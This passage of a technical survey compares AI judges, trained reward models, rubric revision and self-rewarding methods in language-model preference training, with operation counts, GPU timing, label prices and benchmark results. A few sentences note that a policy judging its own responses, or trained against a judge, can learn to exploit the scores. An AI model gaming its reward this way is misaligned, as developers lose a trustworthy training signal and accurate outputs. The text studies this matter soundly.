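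Rubrics can multiply the number of calls again. Weng and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, or 512 per step, and had the judge assess each criterion separately and give an overall score. If each judgement takes its own call, a ten-item rubric requires 5,632 calls per step. The researchers reduced the computation by turning off the judge's reasoning for the least important criteria. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which revises its rubrics during training, used one call per response to cover the whole rubric.

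Extra calls don't always improve the labels. Lee and colleagues got worse labels when they averaged 16 explanations, which takes 32 rounds of judging instead of two.

### Counting the operations

Calls vary greatly in size, so counting arithmetic operations gives a fairer comparison. A common approximation is that a model with N parameters needs 2N operations to process one token. Training on a token takes about 6N, because computing the gradients adds about 4N.

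Suppose an 8-billion-parameter policy writes two responses to a prompt, and the prompt and responses are 500 tokens each. A 70-billion-parameter judge that compares the responses in both orders processes 1,500 tokens each time, or 3,000 in total. A reward model scores the responses separately, so it processes the prompt twice, for a total of 2,000 tokens.

| Task | Tokens | Operations per token | Total operations |
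|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writes both responses | 2,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| Reference policy computes their probabilities | 2,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| Gradient update of the policy | 2,000 | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ | 9.6 × 10¹³ |
| 8B reward model scores both | 2,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| 70B judge compares them in both orders | 3,000 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The judge uses about 13 times as many operations as the reward model and over four times as many as the gradient update. With the judge, the whole step takes 5.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and judging accounts for 72% of them. With the reward model, the step takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴, not counting the operations needed to train the reward model.

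These figures are rough. They exclude the judge's instructions, which can add hundreds of tokens, and the part of the attention calculation that grows faster than the length of the text. They also don't account for systems that process a shared prompt once and reuse the result, which can reduce the computation.

The estimate also assumes that the judge uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models don't, so their total size is a poor guide to how much computation they need. The judge in Weng and colleagues' main experiments, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters but activates only about 3 billion per token. It could compare the same pair in both orders with about 1.8 × 10¹³ operations, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter reward model needs.

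### Why written reasoning takes so long

If the 70-billion-parameter judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning before its verdict in each order, it performs 1.4 × 10¹⁴ more operations. This increases computation by a third, but it increases the delay by a much larger proportion.

The judge's GPUs can process the 1,500 input tokens together. But the judge must write its reasoning one token at a time, and the GPUs must read the model's weights from memory again for each new token. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. If the GPUs can together perform 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and read 20 terabytes per second, processing the input takes about 0.07 seconds. Each written token takes at least 0.007 seconds, so 500 tokens take at least 3.5 seconds, about 50 times as long as processing the input.

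Systems recover much of the lost efficiency by batching requests, since each read of the weights can then serve the whole batch. Each label still takes at least 3.5 seconds, but the GPUs produce many labels in that time.

This works only if enough responses arrive together. Training systems often reserve some GPUs for the judge. Gao and colleagues found that the GPU running their 7-billion-parameter judge averaged only 22.6% utilisation because its batches were usually small. At that rate, a developer pays for more than four GPU-hours to get the equivalent of one hour at full use.

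RollPacker instead runs the judge on the same GPUs as the policy. To make room, it keeps most of the judge's layers in the computer's main memory and copies them to the GPU as needed. It also judges responses as they arrive and stops slow code tests early. Together, these changes cut training time by about 35% for a 7-billion-parameter policy with responses of up to 8,000 tokens. The saving was about 11% for a 32-billion-parameter policy with responses of up to 32,000 tokens, where generation took up more of each step. The training mixed mathematics, code and judged questions, so the figures don't show how much of the saving came from the changes to judging.

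### Judging while the policy is still writing

If judging starts only after the policy has finished the whole batch, the step takes longer by the full judging time. A system can overlap some of the judging with generation by sending each response to the judge as soon as it is complete. Weng and colleagues measured the effect over 100 steps, with the judge on its own GPUs.

| Source of the reward | Generation and judging | Rest of the step | Whole step | Added time |
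|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 154 s | 159 s | 313 s | – |
| Qwen3.5 judge, after generation | 156 s + 247 s | 160 s | 563 s | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.5 judge, overlapping | 291 s | 158 s | 449 s | 43.5% |
| Qwen3 judge, overlapping | 179 s | 158 s | 337 s | 7.7% |

Overlapping judging with generation saved almost two minutes per step, but judging still lengthened each step because it took longer than generation. Even with perfect overlap, each step would include the full 247 seconds of judging and take about 30% longer than with programs alone.

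Changing the judge made a bigger difference to speed. The two judges activate a similar number of parameters per token, so counting only the operations used for reading wouldn't predict the gap. Longer reasoning or less efficient software could explain why one judge was slower. Qwen3, the faster judge, was also less accurate. With the same kinds of rubrics and programs, the reward scored 78.1 on RewardBench v2 with Qwen3 and 85.1 with Qwen3.5.

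The percentages measure delay, not total computation. In the researchers' usual setup, the judge had 16 GPUs, as many as the policy. If the judge's GPUs served only one training run, the run with the 7.7% delay would use more than twice the GPU time of training with programs alone.

While Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, other language models analysed its responses, looked up earlier analyses and revised the rubric. This took an average of 676 seconds and 2.69 million tokens per training step, on top of the ordinary scoring. Analysing individual responses took nearly two thirds of that time.

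When training paused for each revision of the judge's rubric, the run took about 146 hours, 92% longer than with a fixed rubric. Revising the rubric in the background cut this to about 80 hours, 5% longer than with a fixed rubric. The final results were nearly the same, although the judge's rubric could be one version out of date.

The background revisions caused little delay because each took slightly less time than a training step. The reported totals imply that 400 steps with a fixed rubric took about 76 hours, or 685 seconds per step. A faster training loop would have had to wait for revisions to finish, because the system allows the rubric to be no more than one version behind.

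Running the rubric revisions in the background didn't reduce the computation they needed. They used more than a billion tokens over 400 steps. The revisions raised scores on seven benchmarks by between 1.0 and 3.2 points compared with training on the initial rubric throughout.

### When overlapping slows training down

Overlapping judging with generation can also slow training. Peng and colleagues studied models that generate long videos and are trained with judges that examine many frames and reason at length. Reserving some of the GPUs for the judge, so that it could score each video as soon as it was ready, slowed training by 20–29% compared with using all the GPUs first for generation, then for judging, then for training.

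For example, if eight GPUs work on one task at a time, and generation takes 40 seconds, judging 20 and training 40, a step takes 100 seconds. If three of the GPUs are reserved for the judge, judging takes 53 seconds but overlaps with generation, which takes 64 seconds on the other five. Training then takes another 64 seconds on those five, while the judge's three are idle. The step now takes at least 128 seconds, 28% longer than before, even though judging no longer adds to it directly.

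In the video experiments, the judge's GPUs were idle for 64% of each step. The policy's GPUs spent 13% of the step waiting for the last score, because advantages are computed by comparing responses to the same prompt. Weng and colleagues gave the judge separate GPUs whether or not judging overlapped with generation, so overlapping took no GPUs away from the policy.

Generating text also tends to leave GPUs idle for longer than generating video does, and judging can use that idle time. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the longest responses were 25–32 times the median length, so many GPUs finished early and waited. A video of fixed length takes nearly the same time to generate whatever the prompt, so the GPUs finish at about the same moment.

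StageBreaker reduces the waiting by starting to train before the scores arrive. In a policy-gradient method, the gradient for a response is its advantage multiplied by a term that doesn't depend on the size of the score. StageBreaker computes that term while the judge is scoring and multiplies it by the advantage later. Limits on the size of each update make the term differ for positive and negative advantages, so StageBreaker keeps both versions. It also moves some other work to the judge's idle GPUs. Training was up to 1.41 times as fast as with one task at a time, and up to 1.81 times as fast as with simple overlapping.

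The DPO update can be separated in a similar way. Before the label arrives, the policy can already compute

∇ log π_θ(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y₂ | x)

The label then determines only the sign and size of the number that multiplies this difference. Memory is the main obstacle, because that number varies between pairs and the system must store a separate gradient for each pair. StageBreaker needs little memory for this because it trains only a small set of added weights. For a full 8-billion-parameter policy, each stored gradient would take 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

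Developers can also avoid waiting by training on slightly older responses, but then the policy being trained is somewhat newer than the one that generated them.

### The price of a label and of a whole run

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label for a pair of summaries cost about $0.06 and a human label about $0.67. For the AI label, they assumed an input of 830 tokens and an explanation of 61 tokens in each order. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, which gives

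2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

The estimated cost of a human label is based on Google Cloud's annotation service rates, about $0.11 per 50 words, and an average of 304 words to read.

The estimate omits the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI judge. It also seems to count the input only once for each order of the responses, although a judge that generates an explanation first has to process the input twice. Paying full price both times would raise the price of an AI label to about $0.11, or a sixth of the human price instead of less than a tenth.

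Cheap AI labels can still add up to a large bill when training needs a new one for every pair. Having people label the 92,000 summary pairs once would cost about $62,000. A 12,000-step OAIF run needs 1.54 million labels, which would have cost about $76,000 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, or about $0.05 per label without explanations. Labelling fresh responses with AI could therefore have cost more than labelling a fixed dataset with people, although human labels for the same online run would have cost about a million dollars.

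Tsai and colleagues describe a real run more fully, though they do not give its price in dollars. They made roughly 126,000 calls to GPT-4o over three rounds of DNO, about half to produce the teacher's answers and the other half to rate the responses.

| Stage | Time per round |
|---|---|
| Writing five responses to each prompt, on four A100 GPUs | 3–4 hours |
| Rating them with GPT-4o, several calls at a time | About 2 hours |
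| Training, on the same four GPUs | 6–8 hours |

The whole run took 35–45 hours, including about six hours of rating. Rating would have taken 15–18 hours if the researchers had sent the calls one at a time. The rating time was short partly because the work ran on the provider's GPUs, which are not included in the total.

Replacing GPT-4o with an open model that developers can run themselves kept much of the benefit. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the trained Llama 8B gained 8.4 points in length-controlled win rate, compared with 13.6 when GPT-4o was the judge. With Mistral Large as the judge, Mistral 7B gained 9.5 points, compared with 11.7. GPT-4o was also the evaluator, which may explain part of the difference.

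Rubrics also take compute to write, and the amount depends on the number of prompts. Weng and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3.5-397B as a rubric writer, and it took about six hours on 16 GPUs to write rubrics for 1,865 prompts. At that rate, covering all 13,000 of their training prompts would take about 670 GPU-hours, as much as they used to train their 7-billion-parameter policy. They used GPT-5 to write the training rubrics instead. Developers can reuse such rubrics in later runs, so they don't need to generate them again each time.

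### Why cheaper models may not mean a smaller bill

Models of similar ability to GPT-4 now cost far less than GPT-4 did in 2023, but the total cost of judging falls only if developers keep asking for the same kind of label.

Longer reasoning can easily cancel out a lower price. Suppose both of GPT-4's rates fell by 90%, but the judge now wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning in each order instead of 61. A label would cost

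2 × (830 × $0.003 + 5,000 × $0.006) / 1,000 = $0.065

This is slightly more than the original $0.057, despite the tenfold drop in prices.

Longer responses also take more computation to judge. In the training runs that Zhou and colleagues studied, answers to mathematics problems averaged 9,839 tokens. Reading two responses of that length in both orders would take the 70-billion-parameter judge about 5.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, 13 times as many as in the earlier example. Showing the judge only the final answers would take much less computation, but the judge couldn't check the reasoning.

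How much time judging adds to training depends on whether the judge has to generate text as well as read the response. Gao and colleagues expect checking to take up a smaller share of each step as responses get longer. This makes sense for a judge that only reads, since it can process a long response all at once, while the policy has to write it token by token. Peng and colleagues found that video judges that wrote long reasoning, together with policy training, took up 63–75% of the time in each step.

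Harder tasks may also require a better judge. Last year's models get cheaper, but this helps only if they can still distinguish good responses from bad ones, which becomes less likely as the policy improves. A developer who has to move to the newest model may pay as much per token as before.

Developers can spend less by buying fewer labels, and may lose little performance. Tsai and colleagues found that sampling one response per prompt instead of five barely changed the win rate. It reduced the number of responses in each GPT-4o call from six to two, and the number of training pairs from 68,524 to 6,733.

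## Whether a separate reward model is still needed

A reward model takes much less computation per response than a large judge, but developers have to train it, and its training data go out of date as the policy changes. Whether it is worth having depends on the alternative. An AI judge could score the responses directly, the policy could judge its own responses so that training needs no other model, or training could use only the judgments in the original preference data, as offline DPO does.

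| Method | Trained scoring model | Evaluation by a model other than the policy | Judgments beyond the original preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | No | No |
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | No |
| Standard RLAIF | Yes | Yes | No, once the judge has labelled the pairs |
| OAIF and d-RLAIF | No | Usually | Yes |

RLHF has a "no" in the last column because its reward model was trained only on the original preference pairs and extrapolates from them to score new responses.

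### Labels from a reward model or from the judge

Guo and colleagues tested replacing the judge in OAIF with a reward model. They trained an online DPO model on summaries, using labels from the reward model they had built for RLAIF. The resulting model beat the RLAIF model, but it won less than 30% of comparisons with an online DPO model trained directly on PaLM 2 Large's labels.

Both online DPO models learned from fresh responses, so the gap must come from the labels. The researchers attribute it to a stale reward model. But the reward model was also trained to copy the judge, and copying loses accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the reward model trained on AI labels agreed with people slightly less often than the judge did, though the two may have been tested on different pairs.

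The reward model was probably also much smaller than the judge. Guo and colleagues don't give its size, but they followed Lee and colleagues' training procedure, which used PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Researchers could separate the effects of size and staleness by testing one reward model as large as the judge and another retrained on the judge's labels for fresh responses.

Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because d-RLAIF also beat RLAIF when the judge and reward model were both PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The 30% figure is also imprecise, because Gemini Pro was the evaluator and its choices matched people's on only 69% of summary pairs, and because the win rate was not corrected for length.

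Reward models can also be poor at judging unfamiliar responses. RM-Bench tests whether a model notices small differences in the content of responses when their style is misleading. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.6% on the hardest part of this benchmark, worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model with no special training as a judge, scored 78.9%.

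Newer reward models are better. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model from the second Skywork series scored 80.0% on the full RM-Bench. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger judge, scored 88.1% on it in Xu and colleagues' tests, so a small reward model can now come fairly close to a much larger judge.

### Why evaluating may be easier to learn than writing

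Reward models and DPO can both use human labels to learn preferences that nobody has put into words, whereas a prompted judge depends on its instructions and general training. The ability to learn such preferences therefore doesn't explain why training a separate reward model would help.

Training with a reward model and fresh responses usually beats offline DPO on the same labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) tries to explain why. The paper starts from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that makes this advantage surprising. It implies that a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the data and the base model it came from. Sampling new responses from the policy adds no human judgments either.

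The paper proves that offline training and reinforcement learning with a reward model should reach the same policy under ideal conditions. Every policy defines a reward, the sum of the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy, and that training finds the exact optimum at every stage. If we leave out the reference policy and set β = 1, offline training finds the policy π whose reward log π(y | x) best fits the labels. Fitting a reward model to the same labels gives the same reward, r = log π. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness then gives a policy proportional to exp(r), which is π.

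With a reference policy, the theorem also requires that the policy class include the best possible solutions to the offline problem. Even then, it guarantees only that the two methods have the same set of optimal policies. If the labels leave the quality of many responses undetermined, that set can be large, and the two methods may find different policies within it.

The proposed explanation for the gap in practice is that evaluating a response is often simpler than writing one, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. Training a reward model therefore finds a fairly simple scoring rule, and reinforcement learning has to search only the policies that are optimal for such rules. Offline DPO searches among all policies, which takes more data.

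A small example shows why writing may be harder. Suppose a summary can begin with "The" or "A", and each opening has two possible endings. The summaries beginning with "The" have rewards of 2 and 0, and both beginning with "A" have a reward of 1. A reward model only has to score the four finished texts. A policy has to choose the first word by adding up exp(r) over the possible endings:

- "The": e² + e⁰ = 8.39
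- "A": e¹ + e¹ = 5.44

The optimal policy therefore begins with "The" 61% of the time, although both openings have the same average reward. For real text, the policy's token probabilities have to reflect an enormous number of possible endings.

### How well the explanation holds up

The researchers tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of small open models. Every method used the same SFT model, human labels and DPO loss. For the version they call online DPO, they sampled 25 responses to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best and worst as a pair. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

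| Training | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2% | – |
| Reward-model labels on the SFT model's responses | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Reward-model labels on the offline DPO model's responses | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Adding a reward model clearly helped. The researchers sampled all the responses once, before the training run that used them, so the training was not strictly online and the improvement can't have come from refreshing the responses as the policy changed.

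Some of the 6.4-point gap may come from removing the initial distribution shift, which arose because other models wrote the original pairs. In another test, the SFT model also wrote the original pairs, and GPT-4o labelled them. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 56.8%, and training on reward-model labels for the SFT model's responses reached 58.8%, which reduced the gap to 2.0 points. Training the offline DPO model further on its own responses raised the win rate to 65.2%, but that model had trained for twice as long, and this test had no two-pass version of offline DPO for comparison.

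*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also tested tasks on which evaluating should be no easier than writing. When summaries could be only two words long, the reward model raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's wording matches a human-written one that the model can't see. Scoring a summary accurately would require knowing the hidden text, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The reward model didn't help on this test (the score was 0.352 with it and 0.354 with offline DPO).

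Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. Length could explain the first, because two-word summaries leave no room to gain by writing more, and GPT-4o's verdicts on ordinary summaries were not corrected for length. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model lacked the information it needed, so almost any theory would predict that it wouldn't help.

The evidence that summaries are easy to evaluate is similarly mixed. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, small reward models did about as well as large ones. A small model may be enough to evaluate summaries, or there may have been too few human labels for the larger models to do better.

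In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, a model learned an implicit reward that almost always recognised a valid Hamiltonian cycle, but it did not learn to produce one. This counts against the claim in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO's implicit reward is harder to learn because learning it amounts to learning to write good responses. The implicit reward's weakness on summaries may therefore have another cause, such as its dependence on exact wording.

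The experiments still give a practical reason to train a reward model when human labels are scarce. But they don't show that a reward model is preferable to an AI judge, since using a judge also separates evaluating responses from writing them.

### The policy as its own judge

A general language model can both write responses and judge them, so the policy could judge its own. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples. An SFT model wrote the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those that matched human rankings of the responses.

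In each round, the model then did the following:

1. It wrote four responses to each new prompt.
2. It graded each response from 0 to 5 on an additive rubric, with a short justification. It did this three times, and the average became the score.
3. The best and worst responses formed a preference pair, unless their scores were equal.
4. DPO trained the model on these pairs, and the trained model wrote and graded the responses for the next round.

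The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. Yuan and colleagues also report that its grading improved, which can't happen with a fixed reward model. These win rates were not corrected for response length, and this kind of training tends to make responses longer each round.

The training also used two other models. A chat model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared versions of the policy to decide when to stop training. Yuan and colleagues showed that the policy could write the prompts itself. But Claude 2's comparisons were an outside check, which matters because a policy that trains on its own verdicts can learn to exploit them, as Rentschler and Roberts found.

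### Where self-improvement stops

Yuan and colleagues saw no improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning. They concluded that their method mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge. They expected the gains to level off in practice, but stopped too early to see this.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) identifies one reason why progress can stop. As the policy improves, the winning and losing responses become more alike. The gradient of the DPO loss for a pair is

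−β · σ(−βh) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x))

and if the two responses are nearly the same, the terms in the last bracket almost cancel. The proposed remedy uses responses from earlier and later versions of the model to keep the winner and loser further apart.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that when a policy judges its own responses, the feedback stops improving if the policy gets better at writing but not at judging, and the policy may start to exploit it. A method called Meta-Rewarding has the model evaluate its own judgments too and uses the results to train it as a judge. For mathematics, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the policy compare individual reasoning steps rather than whole responses.

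A simpler kind of self-reward shows the limit more clearly. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy. Each round trains the new policy so that

log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)) − log(π_new(y′ | x) / π_old(y′ | x)) = log π_old(y | x) − log π_old(y′ | x)

If training achieves this exactly, each round squares the odds between any two responses. If there are only two possible responses, one that starts at a probability of 60% rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two. This helps if the policy's most likely answer is right, but if that answer is wrong, training makes the mistake more frequent.

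A policy that grades responses with a rubric can do better than this, because the response it grades highest can differ from the one it is most likely to write. Ye and colleagues' medical model improved by grading with a rubric, though physicians wrote the criteria.

### Reusing DPO's implicit reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found a way to label new pairs without prompting any judge. Their method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO and computes the implicit reward

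β log(π_t(y | x) / π_{t−1}(y | x)) − α|y|

where π_t is the current policy, π_{t−1} is its predecessor and |y| is the length of the response in characters. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, the ones with the highest and lowest rewards form a pair, and DPO trains the policy on the results.

Without the length penalty, the winning responses in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. The researchers chose α to bring this difference as close to zero as possible, and a value of 0.023 reduced it to −21. They also mixed in some of the original preference pairs because they didn't trust the implicit reward enough to use it alone.

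DICE raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and by 9.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Chen and colleagues describe this as improvement without external feedback, which is true only after the first round of DPO, because the original pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that a stronger AI model had labelled.

At first sight, it is puzzling that a model can improve by training on labels that it derived from its own training. Part of the explanation may be that another round weakens the pull of the original reference policy. Suppose the first round finds the exact solution for a reward r, and the second uses soft labels from the same reward with the updated policy as its reference. Then

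π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r / β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r / β)

which is what a single round would give with β halved. In the earlier example with rewards of 2 and 1, response A's probability rises from 20% to 40% in the first round and 65% in the second. DICE uses hard labels and fresh responses, so it doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but the calculation suggests that developers should compare it with ordinary DPO at a lower β.

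It also suggests that the gains should eventually end, because each round pushes the policy further in a direction set by the original preference data and any errors in what the model learned from that data. DICE mixes in the original pairs, which can slow this down, but they contain no judgments of the new responses.

Results conflict on whether a separate reward model would do better than a DPO model's implicit reward with the same data. Chen and colleagues found DICE competitive with reward models trained on the same preference pairs. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, choosing among a DPO model's summaries with its own implicit reward improved the results, but choosing with a separate reward model improved them more.

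### Asking a judge only about uncertain pairs

Developers can also keep a reward model for most comparisons and use a strong judge for the rest. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 6,766 human-labelled pairs to compare two responses, and added a layer that estimates how unfamiliar a new pair is. If this estimate exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 makes the comparison instead.

The estimate separates unfamiliar pairs from close ones. Two equally good answers to an ordinary question should get a preference near 50%, and a stronger judge could add little. If one answer is unlike anything in the training data, the preference may be confident but unreliable, and a stronger judge is more likely to help. The estimate won't reveal a bias that runs through the training data, such as a preference for length, because the affected pairs look familiar.

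On RewardBench, the reward model alone was 87.3% accurate and DeepSeek-R1 alone was 92.3% accurate. Sending the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 89.2%, while sending the same number at random gave 87.5%. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% raised accuracy to 91.6% and took 609 seconds, compared with 1,113 for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 107 for the reward model alone. Time fell proportionally less than the number of calls to DeepSeek-R1, partly because it took longer on uncertain pairs.

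Xu and colleagues then used the system to train another copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The policy wrote four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, and its advantages came from the estimated reward differences between them:

A_i = (1/3) · Σ (r_i − r_j), for the other three responses j

This works without an absolute score for any response, so each difference can come from either the reward model or the judge.

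| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| 6.6%, most uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 9.0%, most uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 18.3%, most uncertain | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| 6.4%, at random | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| 17.5%, at random | 28.5% | 26.0% |

The reward model alone produced most of the improvement. The judge added one or two points, but even that gain is uncertain. Sending 6.4% of pairs at random to a better judge lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.6 points, which suggests that chance variation between runs may be as large as the gains. The researchers also didn't train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it isn't clear how large the gain from judging could be.

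The judge's verdicts in this system affect only the current update. The researchers note that a natural next step would be to add these verdicts to the reward model's training data, because the judge would then need to evaluate fewer similar pairs later.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

SAVE, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, updates the reward model on the policy's latest responses but uses no new labels. The reward model gets a second output, V(x), which predicts the average reward of the policy's responses to a prompt. At each step, the method compares every new response with this average:

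a(x, y) = R(x, y) − V(x)

The method discards responses that are close to average, then trains the reward model to score the remaining above-average responses higher and the below-average ones lower. The threshold for discarding responses falls during training, so early updates use only the clearest cases. The policy then trains on scores from the updated reward model.

Suppose V(x) is 1.8 and two responses score 3.0 and 1.0. Their advantages are 1.2 and −0.8, and the update pushes both scores further from the average. If the second response is actually better, the update reinforces the mistake. SAVE can make the reward model's existing judgments sharper and more consistent on new kinds of response, but it has no direct way to detect a wrong judgment.

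The measured gains are small. With Qwen3-4B as the policy, the updates raised the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model's average on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Further training on old preference data gave an average of 76.4%. On PPE Preference, which tests agreement with preferences, the score rose only from 68.4% to 68.6%, and it fell to 67.5% when Qwen2.5-3B was the policy.

The results depend on the details of the method. Training on only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave almost no improvement (76.1%), possibly because it trains the model to favor one over the other even when they are equally good. Replacing the learned V(x) with the average score of each group lowered the result to 68.6%.

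| Training of Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 31.9% |
| GRPO with the original reward model | 51.7% | 30.2% |
| GRPO with SAVE updating the reward model | 53.3% | 33.5% |
| GRPO from the start with the final reward model | 54.2% | 33.9% |

In the last row, a new policy trained with the finished reward model did slightly better than the policy trained alongside it. This suggests that SAVE helped mainly by producing a better reward model, not by keeping it matched to the current policy. Both effects were small, AI judges scored the benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues tested only policies of 3–4 billion parameters.

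### Judges that are themselves trained

Reward models and judges are becoming less distinct, because developers now also train judges on human preference data. A trained judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so it takes more compute to run than a reward model that returns only a score. But it can learn from the same labels as a reward model, and developers can still change its instructions.

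The usual way to train an LLM judge is reinforcement learning with a reward for reaching the same verdict as the human label. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that this works well when the criterion is obvious, as in mathematics. For an open-ended request, much depends on which criteria the judge chooses, but a reward for the final verdict gives equal credit to every word of the reasoning.

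They used the short explanations that people had written alongside their labels. The judge first writes its reasoning without seeing the explanation. A second copy of the same model, which does see it, then supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training minimises the average over the reasoning of

KL(π(· | s_t) ‖ π(· | s_t, z))

where s_t is the text up to that point and z is the explanation. The judge learns to reason as if it had read the explanation, which it won't have in use.

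The best version ignores the 70% of tokens at which the explanation most increases the model's certainty. In one example, the phrase "difficult to read" made the second copy almost certain to name "Readability" as a criterion. Hong and colleagues suspect that copying such choices teaches the judge to repeat particular terms, while the remaining tokens still allow several suitable criteria.

| Judge | Chat (RM-Bench) | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | Average of both full benchmarks |
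|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, rewarded for correct verdicts | 74.1% | 87.4% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on explanations | 76.7% | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on explanations at selected tokens | 80.5% | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Nemotron Super 49B, another trained judge | 73.6% | 83.6% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted only | 78.4% | 87.4% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted only | 79.9% | 85.3% | 84.5% |

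A trained judge with 30 billion parameters can compete with much larger general models, at least those from 2025. In training the judge, rewarding correct verdicts worked best for mathematics, while the explanations helped more with chat.

Hong and colleagues had each of their judges choose the best of eight pieces of creative writing through a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with reference responses. Pieces chosen by their best judge won 63.2% of the time, against 55.6% for the judge rewarded for correct verdicts. They didn't use the judges to train a policy, which would have taken several full training runs. The experiment therefore tests the choices a judge would make at the start of training, but not whether its accuracy would last once a policy began to exploit its mistakes.

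### What developers use

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* states that developers of the most capable models almost always train a reward model and then use it for online reinforcement learning. The paper cites 2023 and 2024 reports on GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, which predate the current generation of judges.

Practice seems to have varied more since then. Some developers in Zhou and colleagues' 2025 study use a general model as the judge instead, and Tencent used DynamicRubric to train the model behind the AI answers in WeChat Search.
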